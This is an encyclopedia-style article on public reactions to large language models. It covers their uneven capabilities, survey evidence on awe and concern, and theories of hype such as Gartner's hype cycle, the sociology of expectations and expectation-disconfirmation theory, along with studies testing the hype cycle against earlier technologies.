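# Awe, skepticism and hype cycles in public reactions to large language models

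## What people saw in large language models, and the questions they disagree about

A large language model is a computer model trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use such models to answer questions, write, program and carry out tasks, mostly through products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Public reactions have ranged from amazement to dismissal since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the balance shifts with each new release and each conspicuous failure. Much of the argument is about hype, meaning circulating promises that raise expectations beyond what anyone has shown. (Scholars dispute whether exaggeration belongs in the definition.)

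### How the models produce text

Large language models are first trained to predict the next word in a text. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a nursery rhyme. Given the word "Mary", the model assigns probabilities to the words that might follow. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next word, "had", and adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, to make "had" more probable. It then repeats the process with "Mary had", and continues through text from websites, books and forum discussions. The units are actually tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model represents each one as a long list of numbers.

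A model can answer questions and write programs by predicting text. If it correctly continues the sentence "The actress that played Rose in the 1997 film Titanic is named", it has answered a question. If the text introduces a Python function that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, the likely continuation is the function itself, which is a small program. To produce longer texts, the model adds a token and predicts again from the lengthened text. Prediction leads fairly directly to fluency, because most of the training text is grammatical and so the probable continuations are too. CSET notes that experts disagree fiercely about whether any of this deserves the word "understanding".

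A model at this stage is called a base model, and it is not yet a chatbot. A teaching series from the University of New Mexico compares how two versions of one small model respond to a message from someone who feels overwhelmed with work and wants to know what to do. The base version treats the message as text to continue. The other version, which has gone through a second stage called post-training that uses example answers and human ratings, behaves like an assistant.

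In pre-training, a model learns to produce likely text, whether or not it is true, so a fluent answer can be wrong. Researchers call such errors hallucinations. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of where people keep an advantage over AI, cites two explanations from theoretical work. The statistical explanation is that even a model with well-calibrated probabilities must produce some false statements about rare facts. The other is that the usual ways of training and testing models reward a confident guess more than no answer, as an exam with no penalty for wrong answers does.

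### Why a hard task can succeed where an easier one fails

Language models can fail at tasks people find easy while succeeding at much harder ones, a profile researchers call "jagged". This means their ability can't be judged the way people tend to judge one another's, by assuming that someone who can solve olympiad problems can also read a clock. Stanford HAI (2026), the university institute behind the annual AI Index, reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of analog clocks read only 50.1% of them correctly.

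Newer models still have weak spots, but in different places. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 85 visual problems, such as counting tangled loops or connected shapes. Three human participants averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which ranks high in reasoning and programming, solved 3.5%. The human sample was small, but all three people scored above 94%, so the gap is not in doubt. The models were current as of July 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since.

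Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) offer one explanation in *Cognitive Dark Matter*. They argue that progress concentrates where training data and measures of success are plentiful and stalls where they are scarce. Their example is a small web application for practicing three chess endgames, each a checkmate in one move. The models they tried, from late 2025, wrote hundreds of lines of valid code for a board with draggable pieces, but most often filled the board with illegal positions. A novice programmer might struggle with the dragging, but would at least check that the puzzles worked. The researchers say that later models may well fix this problem, but that nobody can easily predict where the next fault will appear.

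Errors compound over long tasks. If a task has *n* steps, the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one uncorrected error ruins the result, the chance of success is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. At 99% per step, a ten-step task succeeds about 90% of the time and a hundred-step task about 37%. Mineault and colleagues calculate that models since GPT-4 do somewhat better than this formula implies, but still much worse than people, who notice their mistakes and recover. Making fewer errors per step can still let a model finish much longer tasks. Measured by how long they take a person, the tasks that the best model finishes half the time grew from four minutes with GPT-4 to 16 hours with Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

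*LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, reports a related explanation from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. Karpathy points out that a program either passes its tests or fails them, and a mathematical answer can be marked right or wrong. Developers can therefore reward correct results automatically, millions of times if they like. They have no comparable signal for good prose or sound business advice, so programming and mathematics have seen larger gains, or at least more measurable ones.

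This matters for public opinion because people see different parts of the profile. Karpathy describes one group that formed its view after seeing a free chatbot or its voice mode make silly mistakes, and another that pays for the newest models and uses them for professional programming or research. Both groups accurately report what they saw. The split is an old one. Willison (2023) quoted the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick as saying that nearly everyone in his audiences raised a hand for the free version of ChatGPT, but people rarely did for the stronger GPT-4.

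### When the public met them

OpenAI's models supply most of the early dates. By 2026 several companies were releasing comparable systems.

- 2020: OpenAI releases GPT-3, which reaches developers and researchers more than the general public.
- November 2022: OpenAI opens ChatGPT to everyone, and by The Scholarly Kitchen's account it has 100 million monthly users by February.
- March 2023: GPT-4 arrives, at first mainly for paying subscribers.
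- August 2025: GPT-5 replaces the default model in ChatGPT and meets a backlash, one of the episodes that Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, traced on Reddit.
- Early 2026: programmers take up agents, models that work through many steps with software tools, after what Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, describes as a jump in reliability the previous November.
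- September 2026: OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, for a model that had already helped solve long-standing open problems.

Almost from the start, commentators fitted these events to the hype cycle, a curve from the research firm Gartner on which expectations peak, collapse and then recover.

### Four questions in one

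The question "Is AI overhyped?" combines at least four others: does it work now, will it keep improving, is it worth the money, and is it good for people? Someone can answer yes to any one of these and no to the rest, and evidence that would settle one often doesn't help answer another.

Tests can show whether the models work now if everyone agrees on the task and the standard. Two assessments from November 2026 used different tasks and standards. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged Anthropic's newest model to be "almost" an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as a system as good as most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. He thought its remaining gaps were no longer simple errors or hallucinations. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried that model and five others on actual tasks from the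 research organization Epoch AI, and none met the standard the organization sets for its employees. The two verdicts are compatible because Mollick's definition leaves out most actual jobs, where using a computer is one task among many, and because work that impresses an expert reader may still fall short of what an employer would accept from staff.

Good test results today do little to settle how much further the models will improve. Karpathy has been on both sides of this question. In October 2025, according to Fortune (2025), he put AGI at least a decade away and said that companies were exaggerating what their agents could do, though he granted that the models had advanced rapidly. Some months later he described that year's progress in programming and mathematics as massive. Recent measurements support the optimists on the pace of progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in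 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found fast gains in the skills that AI research requires, but also found that those skills were getting harder to measure. In August 2026 Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, put mostly the same questions to US adults and to staff at Anthropic. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults.

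Whether a model is worth the money depends on who is paying and for what, so a subscriber, an employer and an investor could judge the same working product differently. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, observe that many tasks already do not justify the price of Fable 5.2, and they built their benchmark around fields such as chip design and finance, where they expect the strongest models to matter most. A less expensive model may be good enough for the other tasks, even if Fable 5.2 can also do them. The benefit also varies by user. Sacher and colleagues found that, among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic staff said a task took a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26% of US adults.

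Whether the models are good for people is partly a question of fact, such as how they affect jobs or habits of thought, and partly a question of values, which no benchmark can settle. It is also a separate question from economic success. Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, reported on a survey of more than 7,300 US adults who, taken together, expected AI to grow the economy but not add jobs.

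Two people can agree about what a model does and still disagree about whether it is overhyped. Suppose Ruth and Sam, accountants at the same firm, use the same model to reconcile bank statements. Both say it does a morning's work in ten minutes and mishandles an odd entry about once a week. Sam calls it astonishing because last year's version could not do the job at all, and he expects next year's to handle most of an audit. Ruth calls it overhyped because the firm pays for forty licenses and only six people use them, and because the firm has stopped hiring the trainees who used to learn the trade by doing this work.

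Sam and Ruth agree on whether the technology works, though a colleague who overheard them might think that only one of them believes in it. Sam is talking about improvement, and Ruth about money and what happens to people, so more demonstrations of the model would not bring them closer. The firm's accounts might settle the question of the licenses, and Sam's forecast can't be checked for a year. They may never agree about the trainees, even with all the figures, because Ruth may care about the loss more than Sam does.

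### Awe, capability skepticism and concern

Awe, capability skepticism and concern are distinct reactions. Awe is the feeling of meeting something beyond one's present understanding, and it differs from a high estimate of ability. A first-time user may feel awe at a mediocre poem because a machine wrote it, while an engineer who has followed the benchmarks for years may rate a model very highly and feel no awe. Capability skepticism is doubt that the models can do what people claim they can. Concern is worry about what the models will do to people or to society.

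Concern can grow out of the same impression that produced awe, so the two don't belong at opposite ends of one scale. Awe gives way to indifference once a thing becomes familiar. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) sketches two types of people. A busy manager uses AI as a search engine and to help write emails, and does not see what the excitement is about. An employee of Anthropic watches the models improve all day, "often mesmerized, even spooked". The sketch comes from a newspaper-style column and has no data, but it is plausible that the employee is alarmed because the models seem so capable.

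In a late 2025 poll of nearly 52,000 Americans commissioned by Anthropic (2026), 75% said that AI was at least as good as people at research. Yet even for the tasks at which they rated AI most capable, nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work. People were more willing to use AI where they thought it more competent, so belief in its ability does seem to make people more accepting, but a good deal of unease remains. Anthropic sells the technology, so its framing warrants some care, although a reluctant public is unlikely to be the result a seller would hope for.

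Skeptics can be worried too. Someone who thinks the models are unreliable may worry that employers will use them anyway, or that readers will believe their false statements. Other skeptics are not worried because they expect the technology to have little effect. So you can't reliably tell how capable a person thinks the models are from how worried they are.

The same person often feels both hope and worry about AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, drawn from interviews with users of Claude, describes the two as tensions within each person; one lawyer valued the time saved on reviewing contracts but feared losing the ability to read them unaided. People who had chosen to use the product were perhaps likely to report some hope, but polls of the wider public show a similar mixture. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at the Pew Research Center, told the interviewer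 Robert Wiblin of a "dual sentiment" among Americans, who are willing to use AI for daily chores but still worry about its effect on society. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 69% of US adults expected AI to weaken bonds between people, although 65% of those surveyed had used a language model in the past week and most described their own use in generally positive terms.

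A single survey question can easily hide these differences. Pew asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 9% were more excited, 52% were more concerned and 37% were equally both (Pew Research Center, 2026). The 37% may include people who feel both strongly and people who feel very little of either. Since the question doesn't cover how well AI works, the 52% could include both people who consider the models a fraud and people who expect to lose their jobs to them.

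## Theories of how expectations about a new technology rise and fall

A poll records opinion in a particular month but can't show why it changes. Commentators on language models usually explain such changes with the hype cycle. Sociologists and marketing researchers have other, less famous accounts of why people invest heavily in unproven technologies and why buyers feel let down. Several of these theories could be true at once, because they explain different things: how much attention a technology gets, who pays for it, how one user feels about it, and who is surest that it works.

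### Gartner's hype cycle

Gartner sells advice to companies that buy technology, and its analyst Jackie Fenn drew the hype cycle curve in 1995 to help them decide when to buy. In *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, Linden and Fenn (2003) explain the reasoning behind it. The curve plots a technology's visibility, roughly how much people are talking about it, against its maturity. Visibility rises twice, first because of media speculation and later because of better products and growing adoption.

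- **Technology trigger.** A breakthrough, a public demonstration or even a press release attracts publicity. Usually there is nothing to buy yet, only prototypes.
- **Peak of inflated expectations.** The media discuss what the technology could do to business and society, and startups use the publicity to sell themselves. The first products are expensive and hard to use. Most companies look into the technology without acting. Visibility turns down when users push these products to their limits and the faults become public.
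- **Trough of disillusionment.** Some early trials fail conspicuously, the press loses interest apart from a few cautionary tales, and many suppliers merge or close. The survivors use complaints from their first customers to improve the product.
- **Slope of enlightenment.** Companies learn where the technology is useful and where it isn't, and suppliers bring out second and third generations. At the start of this phase, often far fewer than 5% of potential users have adopted it.
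- **Plateau of productivity.** Mainstream adoption begins, typically at about 30% of the intended users. Publicity fades later, once the technology has become ordinary.

Gartner now calls the first phase the "innovation trigger" but otherwise describes the sequence in much the same way. Recent charts show "expectations" on the vertical axis instead of visibility. These are different quantities, because a scandal can make a technology more visible while people expect less of it.

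Linden and Fenn argue that the pattern recurs because people stay the same even as technologies change. A normal technology takes five to eight years to complete it, and a "long-fuse" one may take a decade or two. They advise companies not to buy a technology just because everyone is excited about it, or dismiss it just because everyone is disappointed.

Linden and Fenn also allow exceptions. "Fast-track" technologies, such as text messaging, come into use within two to four years with little hype and skip both the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies repeatedly go through enthusiasm and disillusionment. Linden and Fenn put artificial intelligence in this class, along with intelligent agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf. "Ghost" technologies basically work, but too few people want them or can justify the cost. Video on demand was a ghost in 2003 and has since become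 an ordinary way to watch television, which is consistent with the report's remark that ghosts might re-emerge inside other products. Other technologies go extinct before they mature, or shrink to a niche, as Linden and Fenn thought the AI expert systems of the 1980s had done.

Each exception is sensible, but together they cover almost anything that could happen. A technology that never falls is fast-track, one that falls repeatedly is a phoenix, and one that stays down is a ghost or extinct. The curve can be proved wrong only if somebody assigns the class in advance. Linden and Fenn list some signs for doing this, such as ease of use for the fast track and dependence on scarce skills for the long fuse.

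The second difficulty is how technologies are placed on the curve. Gartner's analysts decide each position by consensus. They judge early positions mainly by the amount of hype, and give more weight to performance and adoption in later ones. One technology can hold two positions at once. In 2003, speech recognition was on the slope in call centers and in the trough on desktop computers. For *After Hype*, a study of the firms that assess new technologies, Pollock and Williams (2026) interviewed analysts who do this work. One called the final placement a "judgment call", and another described 50 or 60 colleagues arguing over where the dots on a chart should go. A third said that a dot never moves backwards because that would mean admitting a mistake, but in 2024 Gartner moved two AI entries backwards.

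Gartner advertises the result as an "objective map". The analysts demand evidence from one another, so the placements are hardly arbitrary. But people who already believe in the curve place technologies on it, using a rule that favors forward movement, so a series of Gartner charts can't serve as independent proof that technologies follow it. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026), a study of how ChatGPT became an object of hype, repeats an older criticism that the curve is a "folk theory" with no empirical basis. Arie Rip, the innovation scholar who made that criticism, also granted that the curve offers a plausible story about how things go.

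### The curve as a sum of excitement and adoption

The two rises suggest a simple way to reproduce the shape. Add a bell curve, for excitement that comes and goes, to an S-curve, for adoption that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off:

*V*(*t*) = *a*·exp(−(*t* − *p*)² / 2*s*²) + *M* / (1 + exp(−*k*(*t* − *m*)))

*V* is visibility at time *t*. In the first term, *a* is the height of the excitement, *p* is when it peaks, and *s* is how long it lasts. In the second, *M* is the level that adoption finally reaches, *k* is how fast it spreads, and *m* is when it reaches half that level. The equation is an illustration, so the numbers below are not estimated from data and the units are arbitrary.

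In this example, *a* = 60, *p* = 2, *s* = 1, *M* = 50 and *k* = 1, and only the date of adoption changes. In the table, *t* is in years and the values are rounded.

| Year | Excitement alone | Visibility, late adoption (*m* = 7) | Visibility, early adoption (*m* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 | 73 |
| 3 | 36 | 37 | 61 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | 45 |
| 5 | 1 | 7 | 45 |
| 6 | 0 | 13 | 48 |
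| 8 | 0 | 37 | 50 |
| 10 | 0 | 48 | 50 |

With late adoption, visibility peaks near 60 and falls to about 6 before it recovers, as in the pattern Gartner describes. Early adoption nearly removes the trough: visibility peaks near 74 and falls only to about 43, not far below its final level of 50. Excitement is identical in both cases, but with early adoption, ordinary use has grown enough to replace it by the time it fades.

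Early adoption doesn't remove the decline. At its steepest, in year 3, excitement falls by about 36 points a year, while adoption adds at most *kM*/4, or 12.5 points a year. With these numbers, visibility therefore has to drop somewhat after its peak, whenever adoption happens. Even in the early-adoption case, people would see it fall by about 30 points, which they might well call a collapse.

The same formula can also describe the exceptions. If *M* is zero, the technology is a "ghost", with a burst of excitement and nothing after it. If there are several bell curves at different dates and adoption is far in the future, it is a "phoenix". This flexibility calls for caution because a formula with six adjustable numbers will fit many histories after the fact. A useful test would estimate the numbers from the first few years and then try to predict the rest.

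Gartner's curve predicts that attention to language models and corporate enthusiasm for them will collapse after failed projects, then recover as people find uses for better products. Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* already places generative AI, the class of systems that includes language models, past the peak.

The adoption figures fit less well. Linden and Fenn say hardly anyone uses a typical technology at the peak of its hype, yet ChatGPT had a mass audience within months of its release. Language models also show signs of both the fast-track and long-fuse technologies that Linden and Fenn describe. They are easy to use, run on phones and computers that people already own, and moved quickly from private life into offices, which suggests the fast track. But they also attract the kind of fascination science fiction does, which Linden and Fenn associate with long-fuse technologies,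 and companies may have to reorganize their work to benefit from them. Perhaps personal use took the fast track while company-wide use is developing slowly, much as speech recognition once held two positions on the hype cycle.

A decade of intense attention and heavy use with no collapse would count against the curve. It would be harder to judge the curve if newspapers and executives lost their enthusiasm while the number of users kept growing. Press coverage would then resemble a trough, but adoption would not be as low as the 2003 report's definition of a trough requires.

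### Promises that attract money

Gartner's chart can affect the markets it describes. *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a chapter of Pollock and Williams's book, traces how the chart began as a warning to buyers and became a guide to timing, so that the trough came to look like a good time to buy. People in the industry told Pollock and Williams about large American banks that used the charts to decide how to spend their innovation budgets, and about suppliers that changed their plans to fit the charts. If enough buyers wait for the trough and then buy, they help to produce the recovery Gartner predicted.

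The sociology of expectations studies this kind of effect on a larger scale. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that promises supply much of the momentum behind new science and technology, especially before there is a product on the market, when nobody can show that it is useful but somebody still has to pay for it. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, helped to establish the subject as a field. They treat expectations as a cause of technical change, because expectations attract investment and give people a reason to work on one thing rather than another. They also criticize the hype cycle as too linear, because technologies keep changing as people use them.

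Harro van Lente, another founder of the field, described the mechanism in steps. A broad promise attracts interest. Funders and future users turn it into requirements, such as a prototype by a certain date, and then compare progress with those requirements. Success brings more support, while a shortfall leads to a revised promise or to doubt. In *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations*, he stresses that many of these expectations are informal. Official forecasts are a small part of what people say to one another about the future.

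Suppose a laboratory promises a model that can do the work of a junior lawyer. Investors believe it and pay for a data center. A chip company sees the order and expands its factory, law students hear about the promise and learn to use the tools, and a rival firm starts a similar project to avoid being left out. The next model is better partly because of this spending. No one lied, and no one knew the promise would come true, but people made it more likely by acting on it.

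Investment can make a promise come true only if money can buy the missing performance. If the junior lawyer's job depends on something that more chips and data do not improve, the investment will not fulfill the promise. The AI winters, periods when funding and interest fell sharply after unmet promises, show that belief and money are not always enough. Pollock and Williams add that researchers in this tradition often described how a vision was launched and took its success for granted, which makes promises look more powerful than they are. Conversely, calling a technology overhyped may scare off the money that would have made it work, though there has been little study of how often this happens.

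Brown, writing about biotechnology, described researchers as "buffeted between cycles of hype and disappointment, awe and loathing", but conceded that this might be an exaggeration. A field survives these cycles partly because people hold expectations at several levels. Pollock and Williams cite work by Ruef and Markard, in which hopes for a particular project change quickly, hopes for a whole field last longer, and broad ideas about a technology's place in society last longest. A chatbot release can therefore disappoint people without much changing what they expect of AI.

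Applied to language models, this theory predicts that large investments will come before proof, that failures will lead to new promises more often than to most investors leaving, and that a real loss of belief would slow technical progress by cutting off funding. Rising investment alone would not confirm the theory, because investors may just be responding to good results. It would count against the theory if funding consistently followed demonstrated performance, or if models kept improving at the same rate after spending fell. The second condition is hard to test while spending keeps growing.

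### Why a good product can disappoint

Unlike the theories above, expectation-disconfirmation theory, from consumer research, addresses why an individual is satisfied or disappointed. Oliver (1980), in *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions*, proposed that satisfaction depends on the expectation itself and on "disconfirmation", the difference between performance and expectation. In this model, satisfaction then influences the person's attitude and willingness to buy again. Oliver tested the model in a two-stage field study of flu vaccination, and the results supported it both for people who had the injection and for people who did not.

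*Expectation Confirmation Theory*, a summary from Newcastle University, breaks the process into steps. People form an expectation, use the product, compare the two and adjust their beliefs. With *P* for performance as the user perceives it and *E* for expectation, a simple linear version is

satisfaction = *αE* + *β*(*P* − *E*)

where *α* and *β* are weights. The second term is the familiar part: a product that falls short of its promises disappoints people. The first term works the other way, because people tend to see what somebody has told them to see. Collecting the terms gives *βP* + (*α* − *β*)*E*. Higher expectations reduce satisfaction only if *β* is larger than *α*, so it is an empirical question whether hype makes users less happy.

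This example uses invented weights, *α* = 0.2 and *β* = 0.6. Nadia and Tom ask a model to draft a contract, and both rate the draft 7 out of 10. Nadia had read that the model would replace her lawyer and expected a 9, while Tom expected a 5. The formula gives Nadia a satisfaction of 0.6 and Tom 2.2. Even if the next version's draft earns the 9 Nadia expected, her satisfaction rises only to 1.8, still below Tom's with the first draft.

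Later research suggests that this result is too strong. *Models of Consumer Satisfaction Formation* found in a laboratory experiment that perceived performance affects satisfaction directly, as well as through the comparison. If performance is given its own weight of, say, 0.3, the order changes, and Nadia with the better draft scores 4.5 while Tom with the fair one scores 4.3.

*Expectation confirmation theory*, an entry in TheorizeIt's online guide to theories in information systems research, describes another problem, that people who expect bad service and get it are unlikely to be pleased, even though their expectation was confirmed. The same is true of someone who expects a chatbot to invent court cases and watches it do so. Researchers have therefore tried other standards of comparison, including what people want, what they think is fair and what earlier products did.

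Comparison with earlier products matters most for language models, because new versions arrive so often. Suppose that four successive models deserve scores of 5, 7, 8 and 8.5. If users expect each model to be as good as the last one, each release after the first is a pleasant surprise, but the surprise shrinks from 2 points to 1 and then to 0.5. If users expect each model to repeat the previous jump, the third and fourth releases disappoint them. The theory therefore predicts that complaints can increase while the models improve, and that a company that advertises a release heavily may get a worse reception than one that releases the same model quietly.

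Evidence against the theory would require people to state their expectations before a release. Asking afterwards is nearly useless, because a disappointed user may remember having expected more. If those who expected most were just as satisfied as the others after using the same model on the same tasks, the expectation gap would not explain satisfaction as the theory claims. Language models also pose a problem for the theory that vaccination did not, because their performance varies so much from task to task that a single value for *P* may not exist, and one absurd mistake could outweigh twenty good answers.

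Awe needs a separate explanation, because someone who has never thought about chatbots has no definite expectations for a model to exceed but may still find the first conversation astonishing.

### Who is most certain

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie noticed a pattern in who is most certain about a technology. *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) examines the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. Their accuracy mattered enormously, but nobody could test it under the conditions of a real war. MacKenzie returned to the pattern in *The Certainty Trough* (1998).

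MacKenzie sorted people by their distance from the work that produces knowledge about a technology. Those who do the work are fairly uncertain, because they know how many judgments went into each test result. People committed to the technology who don't build or test it themselves, such as program managers and the officers who rely on it, see the final result and are the most confident. Outsiders who distrust the institution, or who favor a rival technology, are uncertain again. This pattern is called the certainty trough because the committed group is at the lowest point on a graph of uncertainty against distance. It is unrelated to Gartner's trough, which is a low point in enthusiasm over time rather than in doubt across a population at one moment.

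Commitment explains part of this, since a manager whose career depends on a program has reasons to believe in it. Distance also matters, because doubts get lost as people pass a result along. An engineer's page of qualifications becomes a line in a presentation and then a number in a speech. A benchmark score can easily lose its qualifications in the same way. The person who ran the test knows which questions were ambiguous and how much the instructions to the model mattered, but a sales manager who quotes the score may know neither.

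For language models, the theory predicts that people who sell, fund or deploy them will make the firmest statements, while the researchers who train and test them will be more hesitant. Evidence against it would be researchers who are just as certain as the sales staff, or a public whose confidence in the models simply rises with closeness to the laboratories. The survey by Sacher and colleagues does not clearly count against the theory, even though it found that Anthropic's staff expected much more of AI than other Americans did. The company's staff includes people from both of MacKenzie's inner groups, and the survey asked what they expected, not how sure they were. A researcher may expect enormous progress and still be very uncertain about it.

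A better test would ask people in different jobs for a probability range on the same claim and compare the widths of the ranges. Sorting people into groups would still be awkward because, unlike MacKenzie's missile engineers, many people who build language models also use them all day and own shares in the company.

### What counts as hype

Researchers can test these theories without agreeing on what hype is, but they need a shared definition to test an accusation of hype. The main dispute over that definition is whether a promise has to be exaggerated to count as hype.

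In 2012, the communication scholar Devon Powers defined hype as "a state of anticipation" that arises as promotion circulates and that ends in "a crisis of value". Bareis takes this definition as a starting point. Under it, an advertisement that nobody passes on is not yet hype. The definition also includes a bad ending, which makes it awkward to apply to something still going on.

Peter Vasterman, who studied waves of news coverage, wrote in 2005 that exaggeration and distortion are unsuitable for an analytic definition of media hype. If the definition leaves them out, researchers can measure how coverage grows and reinforces itself without first deciding how much coverage the subject deserved, which is often disputed.

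Bareis rejects this and treats exaggeration as central to hype. He defines hype as a social dynamic, created by emotional staging and circulation, around a promised gain in value that is attractive but also "opportunistically exaggerated and implausible". Borrowing the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, he says that the people who drive hype, whom he calls hypers, don't care whether their claims are true, so they are not exactly liars. For Bareis, journalists and users who pass the claims on are collaborators, and hype can work through fear as well as hope, since a warning that an opportunity is about to pass also gets people to act.

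He also disagrees with Powers about how hype ends. He argues that somebody always profits, even after the hype fades, because money changes hands and "never gets burned". He is right that one investor's loss may be a chip maker's income, but his argument leaves out the labor and electricity that went into a useless product, which can't be recovered.

Pollock and Williams take a third position in the closing chapter of *After Hype*, which calls for a field named Hype Studies. They ask researchers not to presume that hype is true or false, but to trace what effects it has and when. They borrow this principle from the sociology of science, where scholars try to explain true and false beliefs by the same methods. They reason that radical inventions need support before any evidence can exist, so an unproven claim is not necessarily deceptive, and some inflated expectation may even be necessary.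 They also distinguish hype from financial bubbles, because every bubble involves hype but hype can fade or mature without a crash.

A rival program, critical hype studies, is already under way. *Towards Mapping and Defining Critical Hype Studies* (Galanos, Belsunces Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), which has 21 authors including Bareis, also treats hype as a central force in technology, though the program's name suggests a more critical purpose.

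The neutral approach is better suited to the early years of a technology, when nobody knows which promises will come true, and it keeps researchers from declaring something impossible shortly before it happens. But some claims are implausible when people make them, and a scholar who declines to say so leaves the public without help when it would be most useful. Bareis's definition keeps that judgment but needs a standard of plausibility, which has changed quickly for language models. In early 2023, a prediction that they would help solve long-standing open problems in mathematics within four years would have seemed implausible to many people, but it came true. Under Bareis's definition, the prediction could still have been hype if the person who made it had no grounds for it and something to sell. Under Vasterman's, the answer would depend on how the news coverage spread, regardless of whether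 the prediction came true.

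## What happened to earlier technologies, and how often they followed the hype cycle

Gartner has published its hype cycle charts since 1995, long enough for others to check what became of the technologies on them. Some researchers have also compared the charts with news archives and search records, and others have studied share prices instead. Most of these studies found that technologies sometimes go through the full sequence of peak, collapse and recovery, but usually do not.

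### Where the technologies on the charts ended up

In 2016 Michael Mullany, an investor at the venture capital firm Icon Ventures, looked for a retrospective of the hype cycle charts, found nothing useful and wrote his own, *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles*. It begins with the first chart, which included object-oriented programming, a way of organizing software that has since become commonplace. The chart also included emergent computing, which the public has forgotten, and speech recognition, which looked almost finished in 1995 but took decades more.

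Mullany then tracked the more than 200 technologies on Gartner's annual charts of emerging technologies from 2000 onwards. Only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, appeared early and then moved along the curve roughly as the hype cycle predicts. More than 50 appeared on one year's chart and never again. Gartner also missed the early stages of most of the technologies that became important after 2000. Mullany's firm, Icon Ventures, concluded that the predictions had not held up that well.

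The Economist extended this work in an August 2024 article about AI losing its hype. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through despondency to wide use, and that six in ten of those that enter the trough do not recover. The fifth that recover must be the other four in ten, which implies that about half of all technologies enter the trough. Out of 100, roughly 20 enter it and recover, 30 enter it and do not recover, and 50 never enter it, in many cases because they simply spread.

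These figures are rough because people disagree about individual cases. Mullany lists cloud computing as one of his few examples of a technology that followed the curve, while The Economist says it went more or less straight to success. They also differ over 3D printing, which The Economist remembered as a machine that everyone was supposed to have at home. Factories use 3D printers routinely but few households own one, so whether the technology kept its promise depends on whether you judge it by industrial or home use.

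*Picking the ICT technology winners*, another study of Gartner's charts, is more favorable to the hype cycle. In it, Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen used several ranking indexes to analyze 151 technologies on the charts from 2008 to 2017. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites this work as showing that most technologies pass through all five stages before they become widely accepted. Ten years of charts can hardly show that, because a cycle lasts 10 to 30 years, according to Gartner's Mark Raskino in The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'*. Many of the technologies on the 2008 chart would still have been partway through the cycle in 2017. The positions on the charts are also Gartner's own judgments.

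Lee Rainie, who then led technology research at the Pew Research Center, described the curve as "not specifically based on data", but added that Gartner's judgments often match those of other elite observers. That agreement is some evidence that the judgments are sound, though elite observers tend to read the same news and talk to the same companies.

### Checking the charts against other records

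In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) examined how Gartner had treated the 46 technologies on its energy and utilities charts from 2003 to 2009. For three of these (tidal power, solar panels and a method of turning coal into gas before burning it), they also counted news articles as a measure of visibility and search requests as a measure of users' interest. The comparison led them to "strongly criticize" Gartner's method and recommend that the firm adopt an explicit mathematical model, so that measurements would determine each technology's position. Three technologies are a small sample, but the recommendation doesn't depend on sample size, because without such a model nobody outside Gartner can say what evidence would have changed a technology's position.

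Steinert returned to the question six years later in *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016), which searched Gartner's own technology databases for hype cycles and found "incongruences" in the firm's reports. The paper proposed that researchers look for peaks of hype, disappointments and recoveries within the ordinary models of how a technology spreads and ages, without assuming that disappointment and recovery must follow a peak.

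Some studies have supported the hype-cycle curve. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, describe a study by Alkemade and Suurs of several thousand statements and events that expressed expectations about Dutch biofuels between 2000 and 2008. It found signs of hype-cycle dynamics in all three biofuel technologies. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) fitted a curve of this kind to the record of research on OLEDs, the light-emitting materials in many phone screens. The fit was good "at least at a qualitative level", although the paper acknowledged that the literature had had little success in verifying Gartner's model. Such results show that the pattern occurs but can't show how often, because people who study hype naturally choose fields that were exciting.

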